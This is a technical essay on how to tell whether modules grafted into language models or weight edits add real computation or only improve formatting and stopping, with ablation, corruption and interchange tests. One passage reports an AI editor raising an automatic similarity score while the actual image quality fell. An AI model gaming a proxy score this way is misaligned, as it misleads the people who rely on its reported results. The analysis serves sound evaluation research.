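| System | Sums, 10 digits | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 2 digits | Products, 4 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
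| Qwen3.5-0.8B, answering directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

The baseline matters because the host alone already solved 15 of 20 products of two-digit numbers but none of those with the longest numbers (bottom row). In a separate browser test, Sketchpad solved all 200 divisions, square roots, greatest common divisors and signed sums, typically in 2 to 10 seconds each.

Sketchpad is not a compiled module, and it can handle numbers of any length largely because the outside program lines them up and stores the carries. The model supplies every digit of the result, but it learned only a table of single steps. Without the LoRA, the host got 12 of the 2,446 pictures right, and those 12 only required copying a digit. The unfamiliar format may partly explain this low score. Asking the unmodified host for "1 + 7 + 2" in ordinary text, one column at a time, would show how much of the table it already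 knew. Mohsenvand has published the model, code and proofs, so others can run this comparison and repeat the check.

### Why tests alone cannot cover every length

The finite check works because no step can see the steps before it. Mohsenvand also proved that when steps can see them, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests is enough. The proof constructs a network that gives the right answer by lookup but has one faulty attention head. The head attends mainly to a marker at the beginning of the text, and everything else it reads slightly raises the logit of a wrong answer, by

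4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

Here R is the right answer's lead, n is the number of tokens after the marker, k is how many of them are inputs, and c is the marker's attention score. In a short text, eᶜ is much larger than k and the error is harmless. As the text grows, the fraction approaches 2R and the network gives the wrong answer. If the longest test has 100 tokens and eᶜ is set to 305, the network passes every test and first fails at step 152, when the text has 311 tokens.

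This network is artificial, and trained or written adders need not drift in the same way. But an adder that reads a whole prompt could have this kind of fault, and correct sums of up to 30 digits would not rule out a fault at 40. Evidence about untested lengths has to come from the weights and the program they implement. No sum in the sealed test had revealed the carry limits of the adders built by Rivadeneira Quintero's agent, but the agent could state them because it had designed circuits that use a fixed number of columns.

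## Better formatting mistaken for better computation

A higher score can come from better formatting alone, even on new and longer problems. A graft may make the host put its answer inside the tag the scoring program reads, stop before the token limit, or submit a value that a Python call has already returned instead of repeating the call. Splitting numbers into different tokens, such as single digits, can also raise the score even if the grafted module does nothing.

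Most of the evidence on these effects comes from weight-space programming, in which one AI model edits another's weights without gradient-based training. Many of these edits are too small or simple to contain a procedure for the task, so they give an idea of how far a score can rise without an added calculation.

### Counting found and accepted answers separately

For each answer, an experimenter can check whether the correct value appeared anywhere in the model's working and whether the scorer accepted the final answer. This sorts the answers into four groups: found and accepted, found but not accepted, accepted but not found, and neither. Comparing the same problems before and after a change shows which answers changed groups.

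Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, provides data for such a count. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the help of 50 practice problems and their answers. Sato then gave the original and edited models 50 other problems, on topics such as enzyme rates and the melting temperature of DNA. Both models could run Python up to 12 times per problem, and the logs record what each call returned. Three of Sato's examples illustrate different movements:

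| Before the edit | After the edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the correct rate, 3 per second, but recalculates until no calls are left | Finds 3 and submits it after three calls | Format gain |
| Puts raw counts into a formula for entropy and gets −46.4 | Converts the counts to proportions and submits the correct 2 bits | Possible capability gain |
| Finds the correct temperature, 64 °C, but submits nothing | Miscounts the DNA bases and submits 32 °C | Hidden loss |

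A benchmark counts the first two cases as the same improvement. It misses the third, because both answers score zero.

### Sato's 600 comparisons

Sato tested four edited versions with three random seeds each, which gives 600 pairs of answers. Under strict grading, which requires the right value in the prescribed format, correct answers rose from 44 to 77. Sato's count of "technically correct" answers, which also includes right final values that the grader had rejected for their format, rose from 64 to 100.

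The gain was about the same under strict and lenient scoring, so missing answer tags explain almost none of it. But lenient scoring only corrects for badly presented answers. The more common problem was that the model found a value and never submitted it, and lenient scoring gives no credit for that.

The edited models were technically correct in 64 pairs where the original was not, and got 28 wrong that the original had right. In 36 of the 64, more than half, the original model had already computed the correct value in Python, so these are format gains. In 13, about a fifth, the edited model's code fixed an error in the original calculation. Sato recorded other improvements separately, such as fixes to the way the code read its input.

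The original model could already do some of the improved calculations, but not every time. Sato ran three problems, including the entropy problem, with ten seeds each. Each problem had supplied one of Sato's main examples of a corrected calculation. The original model found the correct entropy in 3 or 4 of its ten runs, the correct melting temperature for another piece of DNA in 6, and a correct gene sequence in 1.

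The melting-temperature problem shows how misleading a score can be. Ten edited versions with ten seeds each give 100 pairs, and Sato's figures fill all four cells, with "accepted" meaning technically correct:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found and accepted | 0 | 13 |
| Found but not accepted | 60 | 9 |
| Accepted but not found in Python | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 40 | 73 |

The score rose from 0 to 18 even though the model found the correct temperature in only 22 runs, down from 60. Sato reused the original model's answers for several edited versions, so the 60 successes come from far fewer separate runs. The totals also don't show how many of the 18 accepted answers came from runs in which the original model had found the correct temperature, which would require tracing each pair from cell to cell.

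A model can also find the right value without knowing that it is right. If one Python call returns 14.8 and another returns 31.4, the model still has to choose between them. An edit that improves this choice changes more than the format, although it adds no new way to calculate the temperature.

Six further edited versions showed the same overall pattern, with technically correct answers rising from 96 to 154 in 900 pairs. But Sato worked alone, knew the test problems, and could see which model had written each rejected answer when judging it. An AI model did most of the Python log comparison. Some gains and losses are probably due to chance, since the two models' random sampling no longer matches once their texts diverge. Comparing the original model with itself under different seeds would show how many changes arise by chance.

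### When a score measures stopping

Sato's experiment followed *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), in which Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 131,072 weights in the same small model. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, mostly because the model kept repeating itself, compared with 33% afterward.

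Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. The unedited model scored 6.7%, and every answer it finished was correct. Its score therefore reflected how often it finished an answer and was a poor measure of how many of the problems it could solve.

Claude made three edits, each with a different budget for trying out the model, and all of them raised the score above 50%. The best one made two simple changes. It multiplied every logit by 0.68, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next token:

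p(token) ∝ exp(logit / T)

Multiplying the logits by 0.68 is the same as changing T from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.68, or 0.88. It also strengthens a penalty on tokens that the model has already used. The second change lowered the logits of four variants of "Wait" and raised that of the token that ends the reasoning. Kundu measured how much the first change achieves alone:

| Test | Unedited | First change only | Both changes |
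|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.7% | 20.9% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K | 11.6% | 39.4% | 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 22.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

Sampling more randomly accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval and more than a quarter of it on MATH-500. The rest came from making the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to stop, changes that contain no mathematics. When Claude edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the score did not improve (9.2% before and 8.3% after). Takehi and colleagues had also found no real gain with that model.

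Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found an even simpler remedy, turning off the model's reasoning mode. The unedited model then scored 41.0% on MATH-500. Syed also trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on correct answers it had produced with reasoning off. With reasoning on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised its score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped with 1,398 weights but worked with 139,750.

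Syed could replace one of these edits with three fixed vectors, added to the residual stream at every position. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three vectors 45.8%. The vectors are the same for every problem, so they can't contain the steps of any particular solution. They mainly help the model reach the end of its reasoning. With reasoning off, Syed's edited models scored about the same as the original.

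Stopping may not explain the whole gain. In Syed's tests, the model edited by Takehi and colleagues reached 52.1% with reasoning on and the full 32,768 tokens, 11 points more than the unedited model with reasoning off. Adding one of Syed's edits at half strength raised this to 62.2%. Syed suggests that the MIT edit improves the model's reasoning. But the unedited model might also solve these problems if something else stopped its loops, such as a program that interrupts the reasoning and asks for an answer. Syed did not test this. Syed also chose the half-strength version because it did best of three on the same 500 problems.

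### Where edits help and where they don't

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had GPT-6 Astra edit two sizes of Qwen3.5 for seven benchmarks. These are the scores on five of them, including some edits that Astra tried and then discarded:

| Test | 0.8B before | 0.8B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4% | 37.8% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
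| SciBench (scientific calculations) | 1.4% | 18.5% | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.3% | 29.7% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.2% | 35.1% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

The small model improved most on problems that need a long written solution, much less on tests of knowledge, and not at all on complete programming tasks. The larger model, which already solved almost all of MATH-500, gained little anywhere. One would expect this if the edits mostly remove an obstacle such as looping, although Hu and colleagues do not separate finished from unfinished answers in these scores.

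One transfer test suggests the same thing. The edit made for MATH-500 raised the small model's SciBench score to 21.5%, higher than the edit made for SciBench did. An edit that taught a method for one kind of problem would be unlikely to do that. The results also varied a lot between attempts. Three separate edits for MATH-500 gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points, and in 6 of 16 runs Astra kept the original weights.

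*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) provides the clearest case of an edit replacing a prompt. Skianis and Likas used simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or adding 7 to a number. When the host model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, received only an input and the word "Output:", with nothing to indicate the task, it usually copied the input and scored almost zero. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3%.

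Four leading AI models then edited the host so that it would do the tasks without examples in the prompt. Most often, they measured how the examples changed the residual stream at the end of the prompt. They then wrote this change into the weights as a fixed vector, often with neurons that add it only when the text has the familiar format. Completed edits by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.5%, but the host had already done as well with examples in the prompt, so the comparison is no evidence of a capability gain.

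The edits also depended heavily on the wording. When Skianis and Likas phrased the tasks as questions and answers, Fable's edits fell to 13% accuracy, while the host scored 89% when given examples in that wording. In another experiment, they showed an editor four wordings and told it that all four would count. The average score on those four rose from 32% to 78%, but it was only 20.9% on five new wordings.

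Some of the edits did contain a rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini 4 Argon computed word length and last letter from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary. The edited model identified the last letter correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the host with 16 examples and 77.5% for a LoRA trained on the same examples. This is better evidence of new computation, since the edit clearly beat the examples. However, Skianis and Likas did not try asking the host to spell the word out first, which might have been enough without the edit.

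### Random rewards and the risk of memorized answers

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of the same kind. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random. According to Syed's summary, this raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so up to three quarters of the ordinary gain may not depend on learning which answers are right.

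Researchers disagree about the rest of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning the model may have seen the test problems during its original training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the later training activates memorized answers. It treats every question the model got wrong before this later training and right afterward as leaked. That is a strong assumption, since a model could also start getting such questions right by finishing more of its answers.

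*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. It concludes that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. This effect occurs together with clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can change the model. The result resembles Kundu's finding that changing the temperature can raise a score.

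Memorization can also raise a score without new computation. It is a serious concern with public benchmarks but hardly matters for products of random 20-digit numbers.

### Controls for format

Experimenters should report strict and lenient scores side by side, but Sato's results show that they also have to search the model's working for the correct value. This is easy when the model uses Python and harder when it answers immediately. Experimenters can read the digits that a compiled module writes to the residual stream. The best substitute for the host model is to count how many of the same problems it solves under several good prompts.

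The host also needs enough tokens to finish its answers, and the token limit can change which edit scores higher. When Syed counted only answers finished within 4,096 tokens, the model edited by Takehi and colleagues scored 6.7% and Syed's edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5%. At 32,768 tokens, they scored 52.1% and 45.7%. Temperature, reasoning mode and number precision can matter as much, so Rivadeneira Quintero compared the grafted model with a host running at the same precision.

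A more direct test would be to train a LoRA on wrong answers in the right format. The experimenter would keep the template, the tags and the number of digits, but replace each answer with one from another problem. Suppose the host scores 10%, this LoRA raises it to 40%, and the module raises it to 70%. Then 30 points of the module's gain are probably due to format, and at most the other 30 to its computation.

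None of these studies includes such a LoRA. Syed trained only on correct answers, and so did Dietz and Klakow when they trained an adapter without a calculator. Their comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of format from anything else the model can learn from correct answers. Training on wrong answers, however, may teach the host to ignore a calculation it could do. Training only on the words and tags around the number would avoid this.

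A much simpler change might achieve the same gain, so it is also worth testing one. In Butkeraites (2026), *Can a Language Model Write the Weights?*, an AI model wrote small networks that help an optimization program decide what to try next. On one class of problems, such a network cut the solving time to 37% of what the program's default rule took. But Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, cite this study as evidence that such gains can come from simple rules rather than from what the AI model wrote.

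Their own experiment shows that an editor working toward an imperfect score can raise it while making the results worse. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that edit an image generator, for example to make the prompt "a cat" produce a green cat. Astra then saw the results, including an automatic similarity score, and rewrote its programs. On new scenes, the similarity score rose by 6.2 points, but the share of images that showed the right subject and matched the description fell by 9.7 points. Some images with a high similarity score no longer showed the subject. An AI model judged the images, and the comparison was exploratory. An agent that edits a language model to raise a strict score has a similar incentive to improve the format first, because that is often the easiest way to gain points.

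### When a format gain is worth having

People who use a model may not care whether a higher score comes from better computation or better formatting. A host that stops and gives the right answer is more useful than one that repeats "Wait" for 32,768 tokens, even if it could already compute the answer before the edit. The edits by Skianis and Likas's AI models also save the user from putting 16 examples into every prompt. A builder can reasonably claim these benefits, as long as they don't claim that the model has learned to calculate.

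Whether such an edit is worth making depends on its alternatives and side effects. Turning off the reasoning mode gave Syed's host most of the same benefit without the edit. In Sato's experiment, the number of unfinished answers fell from 507 to 347, but finished wrong answers rose from 29 to 153. The share of finished answers that were technically correct dropped from 69% to 40%. A confident wrong answer may be harder for a user to notice than a missing one.

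Bad formatting can also hide a correct computation. One of Sato's edited models produced a valid gene sequence, then checked it against the wrong kind of symbols and never submitted it. Another reported the right value without the required tag and failed the strict test. Likewise, if a grafted module computes all 40 digits of a product but the host adds an extra digit before stopping, the score is zero. A builder who looks only at the score may then start repairing an adder or multiplier that works.

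## Corrupting or removing the module to see what changes

The programmer who compiles an adder knows which of its neurons compute the carry. An experimenter can therefore change the rule those neurons follow, work out which wrong answer should result, and check whether the host model gives it. This test is hard to run on skills learned from text. Researchers more often remove the module and measure how much worse the system does, but a drop in performance has more possible explanations than a predicted wrong answer.

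### Silenced, empty and random modules

The simplest way to remove, or ablate, a module is to multiply its output by zero. If grafting didn't change the host's weights, the host then computes what it did before, so we know the result in advance. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore used a silenced adder to look for side effects. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.1% with one of the adders, whether or not that adder was silenced. The original host scored 58.2%, a difference of one question in 1,000.

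Removing the module is more informative when the builder had to alter the host to make room for it. To fit the calculator circuit from *A CPU Inside an LLM* into Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen3.5-4B, Sah widens the residual stream, as LM² does. When Sah kept the extra width but left it empty, Granite's arithmetic accuracy was 24.7%, the same as the unmodified model's, and Qwen's was 73.3%, compared with 73.7% unmodified. With the full circuit, Granite scored 96.7% and Qwen 99.7%, so the gain came from the circuit and not from the width.

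An experimenter can also put random weights of the same size in the same place, to see whether any change of that size would have helped. *PAWP-TTS* (Paudel, 2026) describes a case where it would, in a small English and Nepali speech synthesizer that made the pauses between words too short. Editing 96 of its weights lengthened the pauses 27 times as much as it did the speech sounds, as intended. But the error rate for Nepali speech sounds was 4.93% with this edit and 4.84% with a random edit of equal size. The model had been making every type of sound too short, by 7.3% on average, and the random edit happened to lengthen everything slightly. Raising a single number that lengthens all sounds lowered the error rate by 0.23 points.

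Comparing a module with random edits can also rule out this explanation. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, damaged the weights of models that answer questions about pictures, then asked GPT-6 Astra to repair them. In one series of eight attempts, the repairs raised accuracy by 17.1 points on average, while two kinds of random edits of the same size lowered it by 0.1 and 1.6 points.

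Random weights are a weak control for a compiled adder because almost no random network can add. A working module for an unrelated task is a better control. Weng and colleagues report that their system kept improving as they attached related compiled networks, and that unrelated ones rarely made it worse.

Removing the module can also mislead if the builder trained the host together with it. Saldyt and Kambhampati train the whole host, so it may come to rely on the calculator for small sums it could once do itself. Removing the calculator would then lower the score even if adding it had brought no new capability. The right baseline is the host's score before training.

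### When a drop comes from damage

A faulty module can do more harm than a missing one. Sah replaced parts of the circuit with simpler versions, one at a time, and measured both arithmetic accuracy and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. One part cancels the rescaling that normalization applies at every layer. Without this part, Qwen's arithmetic accuracy fell to 20.0%, compared with 73.7% for the unmodified host, and its perplexity rose from 30 to 1,400. The host had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the low arithmetic score doesn't measure what this part contributes to arithmetic.

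Perplexity doesn't always show the harm. Another part clears the circuit's memory at every token. When Sah removed it, Qwen's perplexity stayed at 30, but its arithmetic accuracy was 51.1%, still worse than the host without any module. The faulty circuit was probably overwriting sums that the host would have got right. A silent module is therefore a better baseline than a broken one for measuring what a module adds, because a broken one may make the host worse.

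An intervention can also damage only the format of a model's answers. One of the repair programs in Aluguvelly's study lowered a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 52.1% to 13.5%. After the edit, the model kept writing past the answer word, so only 23 of its 96 answers were exactly "yes" or "no", down from 93. When only the first word was judged, 52 answers were correct, one more than before the edit.

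### When another part compensates

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a small drop that a part does little. In a transformer, later layers can compensate for part of a missing contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this by running 1,209 factual prompts through a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how every later layer changed. In their main examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, increased its support for the model's original answer.

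Some MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the leading token's logit, but they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributed 10 points to the right answer's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3.

McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish two measurements. The total effect of a part is the change in the output when the experimenter removes the part and lets all later layers react. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter removes the part but holds all the other parts at their original values. In the example, the total effect is 3 and the direct effect is 10. Neither measurement is enough alone. A head that fetches digits in an early layer may have almost no direct effect on the logits, even though the model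 cannot compute the sum correctly without it.

The host never learned to take over for a module added after its training, but it has its own rough methods for arithmetic, and its layers react to whatever is in the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Qwen2 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happened on nearly all tokens and particularly often on numbers, dates and punctuation.

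When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, mostly early in the network. They caution that such large changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use, and that this compensation may be a separate mechanism from the usual corrections. In a grafted model, the host's next layer could partly cancel what the module writes, or partly restore what an experimenter has corrupted. A module that writes to the logits in the last layer avoids this risk.

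Retraining after a removal makes the result even harder to interpret. Aluguvelly compared the AI agent's repairs with ordinary training of the damaged part. On six models, training regained 36.5 points of accuracy, and the agent, with a hint, regained 19.7. But the agent's edits removed 84% of the difference between the damaged and original weights, on average, and training removed none, so the trained models had found another way to answer. Likewise, if a builder removes the module and trains the host until it recovers its arithmetic, the host may have learned a different method.

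### Making the module wrong on purpose

Counterfactual corruption leaves the module running but changes its rule. Suppose the new rule is that 7 + 5 gives 13. In an adder that stores digits in one-hot form, one extra neuron is enough:

relu([upper digit = 7] + [lower digit = 5] − 1)

The module adds the neuron's output to the column sum. For 347 + 215, the units column now gives 13 instead of 12. The module writes 3 and carries 1 as before, so the corrupted rule predicts 563. The host's answer falls into one of three groups:

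| Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 563 | The answer follows the module |
| 562 | The answer does not depend on the changed rule |
| Anything else | The change has damaged something, or the host has made its own mistake |

The follow rate f is the share of answers that match the corrupted rule:

f = F / (F + C + D)

F counts the answers that follow the corrupted rule, C counts the correct ones, and D counts the rest. The experimenter should also run the intact module on the same problems, because a host can answer 563 by mistake. A third run should use the corrupted module on sums in which no 7 stands above a 5. These should still come out right, and if they don't, the corruption has damaged more than one rule.

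Only about 3% of three-digit sums have a 7 above a 5 in some column. The old and new rules give the same answer on the rest, so most random test problems would be wasted. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for analyzing language models, checks for a similar problem when researchers alter a model's input. It warns them if the right answer stays the same, since the comparison would then be uninformative.

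Problems with only two possible answers need extra care. Reversing the even-or-odd rule in Rivadeneira Quintero's web-of-lies modules would flip every correct answer, but a damaged model that guesses would also match the reversed rule half the time. A follow rate of 50% would therefore be no evidence that the model uses the module. A shift toward one answer can also mislead. One of Aluguvelly's models answered "no" to 94 of 96 questions. After an edit strengthened the word "yes", it answered "yes" 62 times and got 8 more questions right.

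The experimenter should report the follow rate separately for problems that the host can and cannot solve. Suppose that on an easy sum, the host's layers give 562 the higher score and the module gives 563 the higher score. If the module raises the score for 3 as the last digit by 10 points and the host scores 2 higher by 4, the answer is 563. If the host's margin is larger than the module's, the answer is 562, even though the module did its calculation. The small hosts in these experiments can't multiply two 20-digit numbers, so on those problems they have no correct answer that competes with the module's.

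### How many answers the test needs

To estimate a follow rate f within a margin of E, at 95% confidence, the experimenter needs about

n = 1.96² · f(1 − f) / E²

problems. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 385 problems if the rate is near 50% and 139 if it is near 90%. If every answer follows the corrupted rule, 60 problems are enough to show that the true rate is above 95%, and 300 that it is above 99%.

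These figures cover only one corrupted rule. The module's own neurons might handle 7 + 5 while another column sum goes through a different route. Testing ten changed rules on 40 problems each would be better than testing one on 400. The changes should also vary in size, because the host's own mistakes are often small, so 563 is a more likely mistake than 567.

### Finding out where the computation happens

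A high follow rate shows that the host's answer depends on the module's output, but not that the module did the addition. If a module only copies 562 from the host and the experimenter adds 1 to its output, the host answers 563, just as it would if the module had computed 562 itself. In Neural Comprehension, where an open gate always overrides the host's token, the follow rate would mainly measure how often the gate opens.

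Corrupting a step inside the calculation is more revealing. In 478 + 325, the experimenter can remove the carry from the units column. The units digit is still 3, but the tens column now adds up to 9 and produces no carry, so the hundreds digit stays at 7 and the predicted answer is 793 instead of 803. A module that copies a finished 803 has no carry to remove, so it would still give 803.

Another test gives the module different numbers from those in the prompt. The host reads 347 + 215, but once the module has fetched its digits, the experimenter replaces them with those of 128 + 456. If the system answers 584, the module is working from the digits it receives. The experimenter must replace only the digits, because swapping the whole residual stream could also carry over an answer that the host had already worked out for 128 + 456.

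Both tests are versions of the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) set out. A researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, including its intermediate values, such as the carry in addition. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, takes the activations that are supposed to hold one of these values in the second run, and copies them into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

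For example, the units of 341 + 215 produce no carry. Putting that carry of 0 into the run on 347 + 215 should change the answer from 562 to 552. A carry from 348 + 215 wouldn't help, because it is also 1 and both hypotheses predict 562. Interchange has an advantage over setting activations to zero because it inserts only values that the network produces in normal use, though the combination of old and new values can still be unusual.

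The experimenter should also check whether the host has already computed the answer before the module acts, by running the host up to the layer where the module begins and training a simple classifier to read the answer from the stream, as Nikankin and colleagues did with Llama3-8B. If the classifier succeeds, the module may be passing on the host's answer. If it fails, this is less likely, though the answer could be stored in a form the classifier cannot read. The module may also ignore an answer that is present, so the experimenter should run the operand swap as well.

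### Swaps that give the wrong impression

An interchange can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen with swaps along a single direction of the residual stream, particularly one that researchers found by searching for a direction that works.

Suppose direction u₁ holds 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't, but no later part of the network reads it. Later layers do read direction u₂, but its value is always 0 in normal use. A search may arrive at the direction halfway between them:

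v = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

In a run with a carry, the stream's value along v is 1/√2, and in a run without one it is 0. Replacing the first value with the second subtracts (u₁ + u₂)/2 from the stream. This lowers the value along u₂ from 0 to −1/2, and the later layers respond to that change, so the answer changes through a route that the network never otherwise uses. A researcher could conclude that v normally transmits the carry, although neither u₁ nor u₂ does.

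Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can include explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to the way those experiments trained and evaluated the swaps. A practical check compatible with both arguments is to measure whether each component of the direction varies in ordinary runs and whether later layers respond to it.

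The problem is small for a module straight from a compiler, because the builder assigned each variable its direction. It becomes serious with training. In IGC, whose connections are trained, an experimenter would have to search for some of the directions. The same is true of a compiled module that its builder trained further, such as the sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compressed into a smaller residual stream.

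### Hosts that receive wrong results

A host that answers 562 despite a corrupted module may have detected the error, but research on ordinary tools suggests that models don't do this reliably. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave language models a calculator that returned wrong results without an error message. The models often accepted the results, although warnings in the prompt helped them catch more of the errors.

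The follow rate therefore depends partly on how readily the host accepts the module's output. A host that rejects 563 as the answer to 347 + 215 is correct, so a low follow rate on such sums would not count against the module. Longer sums, which the host cannot check, would show whether it relies on the module when it has to. Even if a host follows every corrupted result, that does not show that it understands the sum.

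Sah's work on Granite included something close to an accidental corruption test. Granite normally reads numbers in groups of up to three digits, but an early version of the circuit wrote its results one digit at a time. On 60 school mathematics problems, the number of correct answers fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 lost problems, the circuit had computed the right numbers but Granite misread them, for example as decimals. After Sah changed the circuit to write the usual groups of digits, Granite got 42 right. Granite clearly reads what the circuit writes and continues from it, at least as text. But the error was in the form of the number, so the episode doesn't show whether a wrong value would carry through Granite's later steps.

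### The tests side by side

These are the results that each explanation of a correct answer predicts for 347 + 215, assuming that nothing else in the system compensates:

| Test | The host does the sum | The module does the sum | The module passes on an answer | The module changes only the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the module, prompt the host well and score leniently | 562 | Wrong | Wrong, unless the host was the source | 562 |
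| Add 1 to the number the module puts out | 562 | 563 | 563 | 562 |
| Stop the units carry inside the module | 562 | 552 | 562 | 562 |
| Give the module the digits of 128 + 456 | 562 | 584 | 562, or 584 if it sends the digits to outside code | 562 |
| Read the answer from the host before the module acts | Often possible | Not possible | Possible if the host is the source | Often possible |
| Switch off all outside code | 562 | 562 | Wrong if the code is the source | 562 |

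The column for the module assumes a sum that the host cannot do. If both can do it, silencing the module leaves the answer at 562 and the reading test also succeeds, but the carry and digit tests can still show that the module computes. Real results will often be mixed. If 60% of answers change to match a stopped carry and 35% stay correct, the module and the host are probably both contributing, and splitting the problems by difficulty may show which one determines the answer at each level.

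No one appears to have published a counterfactual corruption test of a compiled graft. Sah's removals come closest, but Sah replaced parts of the circuit with worse ones and counted correct answers, without predicting which wrong answer should appear. Rivadeneira Quintero's 330-neuron adder would be a good candidate because it computes the carries in separate layers. There is already strong evidence that its neurons do the addition, since the agent wrote them for that purpose. Stopping one carry in 20-digit sums, which the host cannot solve alone, would test this directly, and 60 such sums would fit into a single pass.

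## Comparison with an ordinary calculator call

A corruption test can show that a compiled module does the calculation, but not that a user needs the module. Many current models can already call a calculator or Python, which makes no mistakes in whole-number arithmetic. Builders therefore claim other advantages for modules, such as speed, easier training and independence from outside software.

### How a tool call works

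Tzamos illustrates the usual route with the sum 3 + 5. The model writes a command:

python -c "print(3+5)"

Software that monitors the model's output detects the command and pauses generation. It runs the command in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do little damage, and inserts the result, 8, into the text. The model then processes the 8 like any other token and continues generating. This works only if the model identifies that a calculation is needed, writes the right command and uses the result correctly.

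The usual references for this method are two projects from 2023, PAL and Toolformer. PAL is the Python method with which Weng and colleagues compared their system. For Toolformer, Schick and colleagues had a model insert calls to a calculator and other tools into ordinary text, then trained it on the calls whose results helped it predict the text that followed. By 2026, even small models such as Qwen3.5-4B were learning a format for tool calls during their original training. Tzamos also describes programs outside the model that split up a task, store the intermediate results and call the model repeatedly on short texts. Sketchpad works in roughly this way.

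### The reaction to Percepta's computer

Tzamos objects that when a model uses a tool, the ability to compute stays outside the model, just as people still cannot fly themselves after building airplanes. Many readers in the Hacker News discussion started by u1hcw9nx did not see why this mattered. bonoboTP pointed out that the tool is already part of the overall system. The same commenter asked whether the benefit was speed or training, and where the benchmarks were. mike_hearn wanted a comparison with a transformer that writes programs for an interpreter to run, and complained that the post's small visual demonstration of this kind made Python "absurdly slow".

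radarsat1 replied that the post did compare its fast lookup with ordinary attention, and that a network with a perfect Sudoku score would easily beat any model that makes mistakes. The second point holds only against models without tools. A model that runs the same solver in Python doesn't make mistakes either.

Since Percepta released its code later that month, anyone can now time the network against Python.

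### Time saved by skipping the call

Suppose a tool call has a fixed overhead of t seconds for pausing the model, starting the code and resuming. Percepta's network avoids this overhead but executes only about 6,000 instructions per second, while an ordinary processor executes around a billion. For a program of N instructions, the network therefore finishes first if roughly

N / 6,000 < t

With an overhead of 50 milliseconds, this is true of programs with fewer than 300 instructions. The network solved the hard Sudoku in under three minutes, executing up to about a million instructions. A processor would finish that many in about a millisecond.

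The formula leaves out the time needed to write the program. The Python command for 3 + 5 is about ten tokens long. In Tzamos's example, the WebAssembly program consists of 20 instruction names and bytes, and executing it adds 17 tokens. If the host model had to write this program itself, it would probably take longer than it would to write the Python command.

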